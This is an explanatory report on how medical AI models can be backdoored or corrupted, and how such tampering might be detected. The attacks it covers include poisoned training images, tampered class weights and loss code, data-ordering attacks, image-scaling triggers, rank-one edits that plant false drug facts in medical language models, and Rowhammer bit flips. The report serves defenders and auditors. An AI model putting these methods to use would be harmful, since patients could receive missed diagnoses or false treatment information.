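In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 altered images, and at most 57 remained after filtering. Even in the worst case, retraining on the filtered data cut the trigger's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. But the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the program removes images from all ten. To guard against 500 altered images, it deletes 7,500, of which at least 7,000 are clean. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, but each class started with about 5,000 images.

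Tran and colleagues also prove that the altered images separate from the clean ones if the averages of the two groups are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart, where $\sigma$ is the largest spread within either group in any direction and $\varepsilon$, which must be below one half, is the share of altered images in the class. If 5% of the images are altered, the required distance is 11 times the spread, and at 0.1% it is 77 times. The constant is somewhat arbitrary, but the proof shows why a few altered images in a large class are hard to find.

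Detection also suffers when very many images are altered. When 10% of Tamang's photographs were altered, spectral scores were barely better than chance (AUROC 0.545). Tamang calls this unexplained, but the formula may explain it. When half of a class is altered, the average lies midway between the altered and unaltered images, so both groups get the same score.

A high AUROC can also overstate how well a method finds altered images. In one of Tamang's X-ray runs, the AUROC was 0.94, but only 73 of the 235 highest-ranked images were altered. Most of the others must have been clean pneumonia images, because Tamang ranks each class separately and all the altered images were in the other class. Flagging only the images that both methods marked as suspicious didn't help either. In that run, it caught 145 of the 235 altered images, while clustering alone caught all of them without a false alarm.

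### What SPECTRE adds

Suppose the four healthy X-rays at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) come from unusual machines, and the network places them at (10, 0) and (−10, 0) instead. The main direction is now horizontal, so these four get a score of 100 and the altered X-rays get 0. The spectral filter then removes healthy X-rays and keeps the altered ones.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by estimating how much clean images vary in each direction, then rescaling so that they vary equally in every direction. In the example, the healthy X-rays have a spread of 7.1 horizontally and 0.71 vertically. Dividing by these spreads puts the X-rays from the unusual machines only 1.4 from the centre and the altered X-rays 7.1 from it. The altered X-rays now score 32, and no healthy one scores above 8.

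The program has to estimate the clean spread without knowing which images are clean. If it used all ten, the altered X-rays would inflate the vertical spread, and every direction would have the same spread after rescaling. *SPECTRE* therefore uses a robust estimate, which a small number of extreme examples can't distort much. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which the filter fails without rescaling and also fails when the rescaling uses an ordinary estimate of the spread.

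Hayase and colleagues report that earlier methods need a significant share of altered data, while their method, SPECTRE, removes the backdoor completely whenever the standard attacks succeed. Later results are more mixed. Kulkarni and colleagues report that clustering and spectral filters failed against the backdoor that Jha and colleagues created by changing only labels, and that SPECTRE had moderate to high success. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested four clean-label backdoors that worked on 90% to 94% of images without a defence. The backdoors still worked on 12% to 90% of images after SPECTRE and on 4% to 94% after activation clustering.

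Other tests outside medicine found similar gaps. A 2021 survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, notes that clustering separates clean and backdoor images poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of images got more suspicious clustering scores than sets that contained backdoor images. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) planted several backdoors at once, and every existing defence tested failed on some of them. Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10 but failed on traffic signs.

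In published tests, attackers who knew which filter a defender used have defeated several filters. A clean result therefore means that the filter found no attack of the kind it can detect, but it doesn't prove to a hospital that the data are intact.

### SAGE: starting from a few confirmed cases

Han and colleagues' own method needs a few images that someone has already confirmed as altered. In their standard test on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two altered ones. A network trained on a separate dataset converts every image to a list of numbers. For each unverified image $i$, the program measures its similarity $s_{ij}$ to each verified image $j$ and calculates

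$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a clean one. The number $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches count. The program removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. With $\tau=13$, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both altered examples and 0.6 to all the clean ones gets 0.83 and has to go. If its similarity to the altered examples is only 0.75, it gets 0.41 and stays.

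Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks, three of which, including feature collision, had no trigger. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 altered images in these three attacks and cut their success rates from between 15% and 100% to at most 5%. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set, and between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the altered images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. SAGE was less effective against the four backdoors, which still worked on 13% to 46% of images.

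The filter needs little computing time, about 30 minutes to train the network once and four minutes to check 50,000 images. In the tests without triggers, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points, which is a lot for a filter that removes so few images. Accuracy also fell with competing defences in the worst of these tests, and one, EPIC, deleted about 40% of the data.

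None of the tests used medical data, and Han and colleagues warn that performance may decline on medical images. They discuss attackers who adapt to the method but did not test any. The confirmed examples may also be hard to get, because in earlier work they cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of altered images whose labels were still correct. A hospital is more likely to get its examples by finding images that don't match the archive. SAGE could then help it search for altered images that no longer have a trustworthy original.

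### When rare patients look like an attack

All these filters remove unusual data, which in a hospital includes data from patients with rare diseases, uncommon machines and small clinics. Tamang found no false alarms on clean X-rays, but doesn't report results by disease subtype, machine or hospital. The same clustering check flagged about 3% of clean photographs in two of five runs, possibly because it picked out natural subgroups. Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues tested classes with natural subgroups, such as cats and dogs combined as "pets", and their filters still found the altered images. But those subgroups were large, and patients with a rare disease are a small group, which resembles an attack much more closely.

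Medical networks do separate patients in this way, as they did with the three makes of machine in the mammogram study by Stanley and colleagues. Suppose one class has 10,000 mammograms, 270 of them from Fujifilm machines, and a hospital uses spectral signatures to guard against 250 altered images. The filter removes 375 images even if there was no attack. If the manufacturer is the main source of variation, those could include all 270 Fujifilm images, and the resulting harm would barely change the model's overall sensitivity.

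Small hospitals can have the same problem within a single diagnosis. Zech and colleagues compared two large hospital systems, and pneumonia was rare in one of them. If both systems supplied equal numbers of images, only 3.4% of the pneumonia images would come from that one, and a neural network could single them out.

False alarms are an even bigger problem when attacks are rare. If 250 of a million images are altered, a filter that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10,250 images, of which only 2.4% are altered. Deleting every flagged image would mostly remove unaltered data.

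A hospital can avoid much of this harm by investigating the flagged images before deciding whether to remove them. Counting them by hospital, machine and diagnosis would show whether removal would eliminate one group of patients from the training set. Chen and colleagues suggest showing a reviewer the average image of each suspicious group, in which a fixed trigger stays visible while the anatomy blurs. The auditor can also compare each flagged X-ray with its original in the archive. If the archive is trustworthy, a match shows that an unusual image is genuine and can stay in the training set.

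## How can settings change what a model learns when the data are intact?

A model can learn to miss pneumonia even if every training image matches its original in the archive and has the right label. The configuration determines how much each case counts, which parts of an image reach the network, and when training stops. Data checks won't detect changes to these settings because the images and labels remain unaltered.

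### Which settings change learning?

Some settings act during training and so affect the weights. Others act only after training, when someone tests the model or uses its output.

| Setting | Example of a harmful change | Result | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | Positive cases count a quarter as much | Estimates too low | Training |
| Loss function | Extra terms in the formula | The model also learns something else | Training |
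| Augmentation (random changes to training images) | Cropping off the edges of the lungs | Signs of disease there are lost | Training |
| Order of examples | Sorting instead of shuffling | The last cases count too much | Training |
| Choice of training cases | Leaving out one hospital | Poor results for its patients | Training |
| Stopping rule | Keeping the most accurate version | A rare disease may go unreported | Training |
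| Intensity window, resizing | Cutting off part of the brightness range | Signs of disease disappear | Training and use |
| Label map | Counting one diagnosis code as "no finding" | The model misses that diagnosis | Training and use |
| Choice of test cases | Leaving out difficult patients | Reported accuracy too high | Testing |
| Numerical compression | Rounding the weights too coarsely | Estimates shift | Release |
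| Decision threshold | Raising it | More missed patients | Use |

The intensity window is the range of scanner values that the preprocessing script converts to brightness. On a CT scan, brain tissue has a value of about 35 and fresh blood about 65. A window from 0 to 80 turns these into brightness values of 0.44 and 0.81. If someone narrows the window to between 0 and 30, both become 1, and blood looks the same as brain tissue. A model trained on such images can't learn to recognise bleeding. If someone changes the window only after release, the model has already learned to recognise bleeding, but the images it receives no longer show it.

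A label map links diagnosis codes or output numbers to the names of findings. Reversing it in the released software would swap "pneumonia" and "no finding" for every patient, which any test would reveal. Assigning the code for one type of pneumonia to "no finding" before training is harder to notice. It works like flipping those patients' labels, but the labels in the hospital's database remain correct.

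The stopping rule can look reasonable and still do harm. In the collection used for the 2017 pneumonia classifier, 1.2% of images have a pneumonia label, so a model that never predicts pneumonia is 98.8% accurate. A rule that keeps the most accurate version may therefore keep one that detects almost no pneumonia.

Numerical compression saves memory by rounding each weight to one of, say, 256 values. If these values cover the range from −1 to 1, they are about 0.008 apart. If someone widens the range to between −10 and 10, the gap grows to about 0.08, and weights between about −0.04 and 0.04 become zero.

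### A class weight that imitates flipped labels

Suppose a share $p$ of patients with similar X-rays have pneumonia, and all the labels are correct. The loss multiplies each positive case by $w$ and each negative case by 1. If the model gives these patients an estimate $q$, the average loss is

$$-w\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest when

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

With $p=0.2$ and $w=0.25$, the model learns an estimate of about 0.059. If the clinic reports pneumonia above a threshold of 0.1, the software now misses these patients. Flipping 75% of the positive labels would give an estimate of $(1-0.75)\times0.2=0.05$, which is nearly the same. The two attacks differ more for patients whose disease is obvious:

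| Correct estimate | With a class weight of 0.25 | With 75% of positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.225 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the model with the changed weight reports only patients whose true probability is above 0.31, and the model trained on the flipped labels reports only those above 0.40.

Extreme class weights can be legitimate, which makes tampering harder to recognise. The 2017 classifier counted a positive case about 82 times as much as a negative one. A patient with a true probability of 0.5 would get an estimate of 0.988 with these weights, and 0.012 if someone swapped them.

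A changed class weight leaves evidence that flipped labels don't. If an attacker flips 75% of the positive labels in the training and validation sets, 5% of these patients have a positive label and the model's average estimate is also 5%, so the two agree. With the changed weight, the average estimate is 5.9% but 20% of the validation labels are positive. An auditor can allow for the approved weight by converting each estimate back to a probability:

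$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}$$

If the results still don't match the labels, the model may have trained with a different weight, but other faults can also cause a mismatch.

Choosing a new threshold on trustworthy validation data can repair the damage, as it can with flipped labels, unless the change affects only a group that the model can recognise. That could happen if the training script weights each hospital's cases separately, perhaps to balance the hospitals.

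### Backdoors in the loss code

Replacing the code that calculates the loss gives an attacker more control than changing a number in it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) that this can create a backdoor even when the training data are clean. Their attacker can't see the data, watch the training or inspect the finished model. The altered code copies some images, gives each copy a trigger and a false label, and adds the loss on these copies to the ordinary loss. The copies exist only in memory, so a search of the stored dataset can't find them.

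Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a standard image network on the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet. It classified 65.3% of ordinary test images correctly both with and without the backdoor. When the images contained a nine-pixel pattern, the backdoored model classified 99% of them as "hen". In another test, the trigger was a film director's name, and the model gave a positive rating to 98% of the reviews that mentioned him. The attacker didn't have to alter those reviews when the model was in use. A medical equivalent might use a phrase or an implant that already occurs in some patients' data, though the researchers tested no medical models.

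A later attack puts the malicious code in the runtime, the software that executes the training calculations. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on, presented as a way to speed up training, that changes the model while leaving the data and the training script intact. One version flips the labels of a chosen subgroup in memory. Another strengthens the effect of a poisoned image supplied by an accomplice. One such image was enough to create a backdoor with a success rate above 97% on three sets of everyday photographs. Five malware scanners did not flag the add-on. A signature on the add-on can show which package the engineer installed, but not what the package does during training.

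### The order of the examples

The order of the cases affects what a model learns because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so training programs normally shuffle the cases. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each batch of cases moves it halfway towards the value that fits the batch best. That value is 1 for batch A and −1 for batch B. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, the same data leave it at 0.25, because the later batch has more influence.

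For a real network and a small step size $\eta$, the difference between the two results is approximately

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B)$$

$g$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss on a batch changes with each weight, and $H$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Random shuffling makes most of these differences cancel out over many steps, but an attacker who controls the order can make them add up.

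Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested the effect of reordering training data on CIFAR-10. Their attacker had no access to the model and used a smaller one to estimate how difficult each image was. Rearranging whole batches of 32 images lowered test accuracy from 90.5% to 78.2% at worst. Rearranging individual images across batches reduced it to roughly the level of random guessing for most of the training. Rearranging whole batches had less effect on a news article task, where accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the program drew new batches in each pass through the data. Drawing new batches didn't prevent the damage from rearranging individual images.

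Shumailov and colleagues also created backdoors from unaltered images. The trigger worked on 91% of test images when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker couldn't, though the rates varied widely between target classes. These figures are for a pattern that affected 30% of the image, and a different pattern worked much less well. The method repeats some images and leaves others out as well as changing their order, so a log of how often the program used each image could reveal the attack.

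Later work leaves the danger to medical models uncertain. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, moved 100 chosen images to the front of the 60,000 in MNIST. In a single run, accuracy after five passes through the data was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, found a much larger effect on an arithmetic task. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy, while random order of the same examples led to 0.3%. Because ordinary shuffling failed, the result is better evidence that order can help a model learn than that it can ruin a model that would otherwise work.

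Batch size can also determine whether a poisoning attack succeeds. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) covers models that describe computer code. It reports that, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time when the model processed one example at a time and less than 5% of the time with batches of 32. An engineer could therefore make someone else's weak poisoning attack effective by changing an ordinary setting.

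### Resizing

Suppose a script shrinks an X-ray from 2,240 to 224 pixels on each side by keeping one pixel from every block of 100 and discarding the other 99. If an attacker alters the pixels that the script keeps, the network can receive a very different picture from the one a radiologist sees at full size. *Decamouflage* (2020) describes a demonstration of this by Xiao and colleagues and illustrates it with a photograph that looks like a sheep at full size and a wolf after shrinking.

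*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applies the idea to training data, where it can hide a trigger from people who inspect the full-size images. The attack alters image files, but its success depends on which scaling method is set. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), it works because many scaling methods give some pixels much more influence than others. Area scaling prevents this by averaging all the pixels in each block. In the example, changing one pixel in a block of 100 could then shift the result by at most 2.55 of the 255 brightness levels. Switching from area scaling to a method that skips pixels would remove this protection, and the change might look like a harmless way to save time. Reviewers can look for hidden changes by viewing images at the size the network receives.

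Altered preprocessing can also do harm after a model is released. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites a study in which researchers compromised 81.56% of 320 mobile apps by adding code that changed images before they reached the model. They didn't need to know anything about the models.

### Security flaws in MONAI

MONAI (Medical Open Network for AI) is a popular toolkit for building medical imaging models. In September 2025, security databases published two flaws in how it loads files. Both involve deserialization, the process of turning stored data back into objects a program can use. If deserialization is done unsafely, a malicious file can run code as it loads. That code could change a class weight, the training data or the finished model, depending on the training program's permissions.

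The first flaw concerns data files. MITRE's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) lists MONAI versions up to and including 1.5.0 as affected and says no fixed version was known at publication. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025), updated later that month, links to a change in MONAI's code. Kodem Security's *CVE-2025-58757* gives 1.5.1 as the fixed version. Kodem is a commercial security company, so a hospital should confirm this with MONAI's developers.

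The second flaw concerns checkpoints, the files in which training programs save weights. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-141* (2025) explains that one part of MONAI 1.5.0 loads them safely while other parts don't. Developers often download checkpoints to save training time, so an attacker could target developers by publishing a malicious one. The entry was last updated in May 2026 but still includes the original statement that no fix was known, which doesn't establish whether a later version is safe.

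These entries describe weaknesses, not attacks on hospitals. Configuration files can pose a similar risk in any toolkit that runs functions named in them. A reviewer who expects such a file to contain only numbers may overlook a line that starts a program.

### Has anyone interfered with training?

According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, claims that a former intern tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages* that a Beijing court accepted the case.

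The dismissal and the lawsuit are well documented, but the tampering remains an allegation, since the news reports don't include a court ruling. ByteDance says the interference affected one research project and no official projects. The company also rejected rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and of damage involving thousands of graphics processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. The project wasn't medical, and the reports don't explain which settings or calculations he allegedly changed, so they give little evidence of which check would have caught it.

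### Reviewing settings

A version history records who changed each line of a script or configuration file, and when. It would show that someone changed the class weight from 1 to 0.25. However, engineers can often override the file by entering a different value when they start a run, and the history wouldn't show that. The history also wouldn't record a new default value in an updated library.

Many teams require a second engineer to approve each change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote that manual review was then the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine learning frameworks. The automatic tests in three popular code collections checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. A reviewer has a good chance of noticing an unexplained block of code, but a number is harder to judge. A weight of 0.25 could be a sensible correction for a training set with too many positive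 cases, so the reviewer needs to know the reason for the change and its expected effect. Review also fails if the two engineers cooperate, or if the malicious code is in a library that neither of them reads.

A program can compare every setting with an approved configuration before training starts, which catches small changes that a reviewer might miss. A signature can show that nobody has replaced the approved file. Neither check can show whether the approved values were right. The training code may also ignore the file or calculate a setting from the data. For example, if a script derives class weights from the labels, the file may contain only an instruction to balance the classes, not the weights themselves.

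The training program should therefore record the class weights in the loss, the label map, and the library versions it actually uses, and save a few images as they enter the network. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers also be able to show the source of the randomness used to choose batches. If the program saves its random seed (the number that determines the shuffle) and the cases in each batch, an auditor can recreate the order. But a compromised runtime could log the approved settings while using others.

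Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose detecting altered loss code by comparing the computational graph, the list of operations that produce the loss, with a signed copy that an expert has checked. The extra loss for a backdoor adds operations, so the graphs would differ. The program has to repeat the comparison at every training step because an attack may be active in only some of them. The method assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code, which isn't true if the runtime is malicious. It would also probably miss a changed class weight, since multiplying by 0.25 is the same operation as multiplying by 1.

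### Repeating a short run

An auditor can catch the changed class weight by repeating one training step on a separate, trusted computer with the same starting weights, the same batch and the approved configuration. Suppose the model estimates a 0.1 probability of pneumonia for a patient who has it. That patient adds 2.30 to the loss with the approved class weight of 1, but only 0.58 with a class weight of 0.25.

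Longer runs are harder to compare because honest runs also differ. The order of cases, random changes to images and tiny differences between processors all affect the weights, and these effects build up with every step. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, therefore repeat short stretches of training on servers from different cloud companies. Honest servers should return models that behave alike, so the method flags the main server's model if it differs too much from theirs. In tests where half of the servers were malicious and each of these planted its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious servers.

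That figure applies to stretches that the client chose to repeat. In the worst case, one altered step is enough to plant a backdoor, and the chance of checking the right stretch is

$$\frac{m\,k}{T}$$

where $m$ is the number of repeated stretches, $k$ is the number of steps in each and $T$ is the total number of steps. One of Jia and colleagues' training runs had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating five of them would give an 11% chance. With three servers in total, the client would pay for about 22% more training. A network often forgets a backdoor unless the attacker reinforces it, which improves the odds. If the attacker has to alter ten of the 45 stretches, five randomly chosen checks have a 73% chance of including at least one of them.

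The method assumes that the malicious servers don't cooperate. It also tests only whether a server followed the client's instructions. If the client's own configuration contains the wrong class weight, every honest server will use it and their results will agree. The auditor should therefore repeat the run from the approved configuration, using a fresh installation of the software from a trusted source so that the same malicious library can't alter both runs in the same way.

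## What does editing the weights do, and can the edit be seen?

Repeating a stretch of training can't reveal a change made after training ends. Anyone who can write to the finished weights file can change a model's answers without touching the data, labels or configuration. Such an edit can affect a single fact and leave almost everything else unchanged.

### Changing one answer

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers that represents the input and multiplies it by a matrix, which is a table of weights. Imagine a layer with two inputs and two outputs whose matrix returns whatever it receives. The input (1, 0) stands for a question about one drug and (0, 1) for a question about another. An attacker wants the first question to get the second drug's answer, so the attacker adds another matrix to the weights:

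$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two columns of the result are the layer's outputs for the two questions. Both are now (0, 1), which is wrong for the first drug and still right for the second. A test that asks only about the second drug gives the same result as before.

This is a rank-one change, which means that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of a single list, here (1, 0). In general, to make an input $k$ produce $v^*$ instead of its usual output $Wk$, the attacker can add

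$$\Delta=\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

The output for any other input $x$ then moves by a fraction $k^\top x/k^\top k$ of the same change. For (0, 1), the fraction is zero. For (0.9, 0.1), which might be a paraphrase of the first question, it is 0.9, and the output becomes (0, 1) as well. In a real network, few questions have a fraction of exactly zero, so an edit usually moves some other answers a little.

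### False facts in medical language models

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of edit to language models in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. They relied on earlier research suggesting that certain matrices turn a representation of a subject, such as insulin, into a representation of what the model associates with it. They edited one layer, about 1.1% of a model's weights, which is about 66 million weights in a model with six billion.

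The test set contained 1,025 false biomedical facts. One prompt began "Insulin is a common medication that treats", and the edit was meant to change the completion from hyperglycemia (high blood sugar) to hypoglycemia (low blood sugar). On average, the edits made the false completion much more probable and the correct one less probable. The same happened with paraphrased prompts. A language model wrote the test prompts, and a doctor who checked 50 entries found 47 consistent with the intended false statement.

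The edits also affected longer answers. After an edit about nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, a model described it in several contexts as a treatment for high blood sugar. Han and colleagues conclude that the model integrates the false fact into its wider knowledge and can reason with it. The two-by-two example offers a simpler explanation, that editing one answer also changes the answers to questions with similar representations. A later paper, *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), also weighs against their conclusion. It found a clear gap between planting a false fact and getting the model to reason coherently with it.

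In a second experiment, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to edit Llama-3. The edited model's answers differed from the original's 36.0% of the time. This includes any changed answer, whether or not it matched the false statement.

The paper also compares the rank-one edit with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning on the false statement produced the target answer less reliably, carried over less well to paraphrases and related questions, and disturbed unrelated answers more. The paper treats fine-tuning as similar to data poisoning. But an attacker who poisons data would usually supply many examples, so the comparison doesn't show that editing is the stronger attack in general.

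All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights and are now old. GPT-J dates from 2021, Llama-2 and its medical version Meditron from 2023, and Llama-3 from 2024.

### Would ordinary tests notice?

Han and colleagues describe these attacks as hard to detect because the models' perplexity didn't change. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

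$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity barely changes when an edit inserts a single false fact. If a test text has 70,000 tokens and an edit lowers the probability of one of them from 0.5 to 0.001, perplexity rises by less than 0.01%.

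Some edits cause wider damage. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, made single rank-one edits to three general-purpose models. Average perplexity rose from 17.8 to 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the three, but only from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen2.5 and from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama-3.2. In extreme cases perplexity went above a million, which any test would reveal. But to notice a rise as small as Llama-3.2's, an auditor would need to know the model's perplexity before the edit.

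Medical questions may be a more sensitive test. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, edited Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 to correct wrong answers to medical exam questions. Their aim was the opposite of an attacker's, but one of their methods was the same rank-one edit. It succeeded in only 23% to 50% of cases, compared with reported rates above 90% in earlier tests on general facts. The edited models also correctly answered only 56% to 63% of the other questions they had got right before the edit.

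Some of that loss may come from the choice of questions, because a model can guess a correct answer by luck and a small disturbance may be enough to change it. Even so, a hospital with an earlier score for comparison would almost certainly notice a loss of about 40%. A newer editing method did less damage, preserving up to 87% of the correct answers. The success rates are not directly comparable with those of Han and colleagues, who mostly measured whether a model completed a sentence with the planted words.

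### Poisoned answers and larger weights

Fine-tuning also changes a model's weights. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked whether those changes could expose an attack. They fine-tuned several models on either normal or deliberately harmful answers about 1,000 hospital patients. One task was to decide whether a patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine. The table gives the share of about 200 other patients for whom each model recommended the vaccine.

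| Model | Fine-tuned on normal answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% | 1.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (a medical model) | 88.6% | 2.5% |

The attack needs no trigger, so a hospital that asked the model about vaccines would see the effect immediately. It might still not recognise an attack, because models can differ widely before any fine-tuning. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient at that stage, and Llama-2 70B to only 8%.

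Yang and colleagues report that the poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on general medical benchmarks. For GPT-4o, however, the model fine-tuned on poisoned vaccine answers scored 69.9% on the MedMCQA benchmark, while its counterpart with normal answers scored 73.6%, a gap more than three times its standard error. On another benchmark, PubMedQA, the three models fine-tuned on normal answers for different tasks ranged from 61.6% to 67.7%, so an auditor with only one model couldn't treat a drop of a few points as evidence of poisoning.

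The researchers then looked at the weights of Llama-3.3 70B. They had fine-tuned it with adapters, a method that leaves each original matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, while an adapter of rank 64, the size they used, has only 512,000.

Yang and colleagues recorded the largest weight in each adapter matrix, ignoring its sign, for models whose training data contained 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned answers. This maximum tended to be higher with more poison, more clearly in $B$ than in $A$. They suggest, plausibly, that pushing a model away from its usual behaviour requires larger changes to the weights.

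This also explains why the size of the weights is a doubtful check. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for an unusual but legitimate task, such as writing reports in a strict local format, may have to push it far from its usual behaviour. More training steps or a larger step size could have the same effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, without a baseline, it is hard to say whether one model's weights are unusually large. A developer could create a baseline by fine-tuning the same original model several times on trusted data with the same settings. An auditor should measure the product of $A$ and $B$, because only the product affects the model's outputs and the size of either matrix alone can mislead. If the supplier has added the product to $W$ and released a single file, the auditor can't separate the two without the original $W$.

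Low poisoned shares are a bigger problem, partly because the comparison includes none between 0% and 50%. If the increase in the maximum values were proportional to the share, poisoning 1% of the answers would cause a fiftieth of the increase seen at 50%, which normal variation between training runs might easily hide. Low shares did less harm in these experiments, where the attack needed many poisoned answers to reach full strength. But Souly and colleagues showed that a backdoor can work with 250 poisoned documents, and nothing in the adapter results suggests that so few examples would produce noticeably larger weights.

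Reducing the largest adapter weights weakened the attack on some tasks. The share of patients for whom the poisoned model recommended an unnecessary X-ray fell from 100% to 72% at best, which would still be far too high for a clinic.

### Models that arrive already altered

Language models often pass from one group to another. Han and colleagues describe the usual route, in which a group downloads a model from a public repository, fine-tunes it and uploads the new version for others. A false fact planted in the first model could therefore reach groups that have never heard of the attacker.

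Whether an edit survives later training depends partly on which weights that training changes. Adapter training leaves the original matrices unchanged, so the edit stays in them, although the adapter may counteract it. Full fine-tuning changes every layer and could weaken the edit, but this is less likely if the training data contains nothing about the edited fact. For example, fine-tuning a model on a hospital's radiology reports is unlikely to correct a false maximum dose for a painkiller.

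Image models have the same problem. Suppose a supplier alters the early layers of a network so that any X-ray with a certain mark gets the same representation as a healthy X-ray. A hospital then trains only a new last layer on its own clean data. That layer receives the same input for a marked X-ray showing pneumonia as for a healthy one, so it must give both the same answer. The hospital can check every image and label in its own archive and still release a model with a backdoor.

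Yang and colleagues recommend using fine-tuned models only from trusted sources. This lowers the risk, but a trusted source may have started from an altered model.

### Changes in memory

The weights can also change in memory after a program loads them, while the file on disk stays the same. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Rapidly reading the same memory rows over and over can disturb the charge in nearby rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, an effect called Rowhammer.

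Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, changed bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor used in workstations and in the cloud. The attacker must run programs on the same processor as the victim, which is possible when cloud customers take turns on it. The researchers attacked five networks that classify everyday photographs into 1,000 classes, with initial accuracies between 57% and 80%. Changing one bit reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

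The damage depends on which bit changes. The networks stored each weight in 16 bits, some of which set its order of magnitude. Flipping the most significant of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A weight that large can overwhelm everything else in its layer. Flipping bits further down changes the weight by a few per cent or less, and in the experiment this lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

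A model reduced to guessing is easy to notice, but a backdoor would be much harder to see. *BridgeHammer* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a single bit was enough to create one in some models. However, *ROBBIN* (2026) calls existing attacks of this kind unreliable. Each memory chip has its own weak spots, so an attack that works on one chip may not work on another, and accidental changes to other bits can ruin the model. These experiments didn't involve medical models either.

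The 2025 attack worked with error correction switched off. This feature stores extra bits that let the processor repair a single wrong bit in a block of memory, and using it slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that attacks remain possible with error correction switched on, by causing several errors in the same block, which it can't always repair. Error correction is still worth having because it repairs the most common errors.

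A hospital can lower the risk further by not sharing the processor with outside users. It can also regularly test the model on a few images with known answers and reload the weights from a trusted file, which removes any change that exists only in memory. The test images would reveal a collapse in accuracy but probably not a backdoor.

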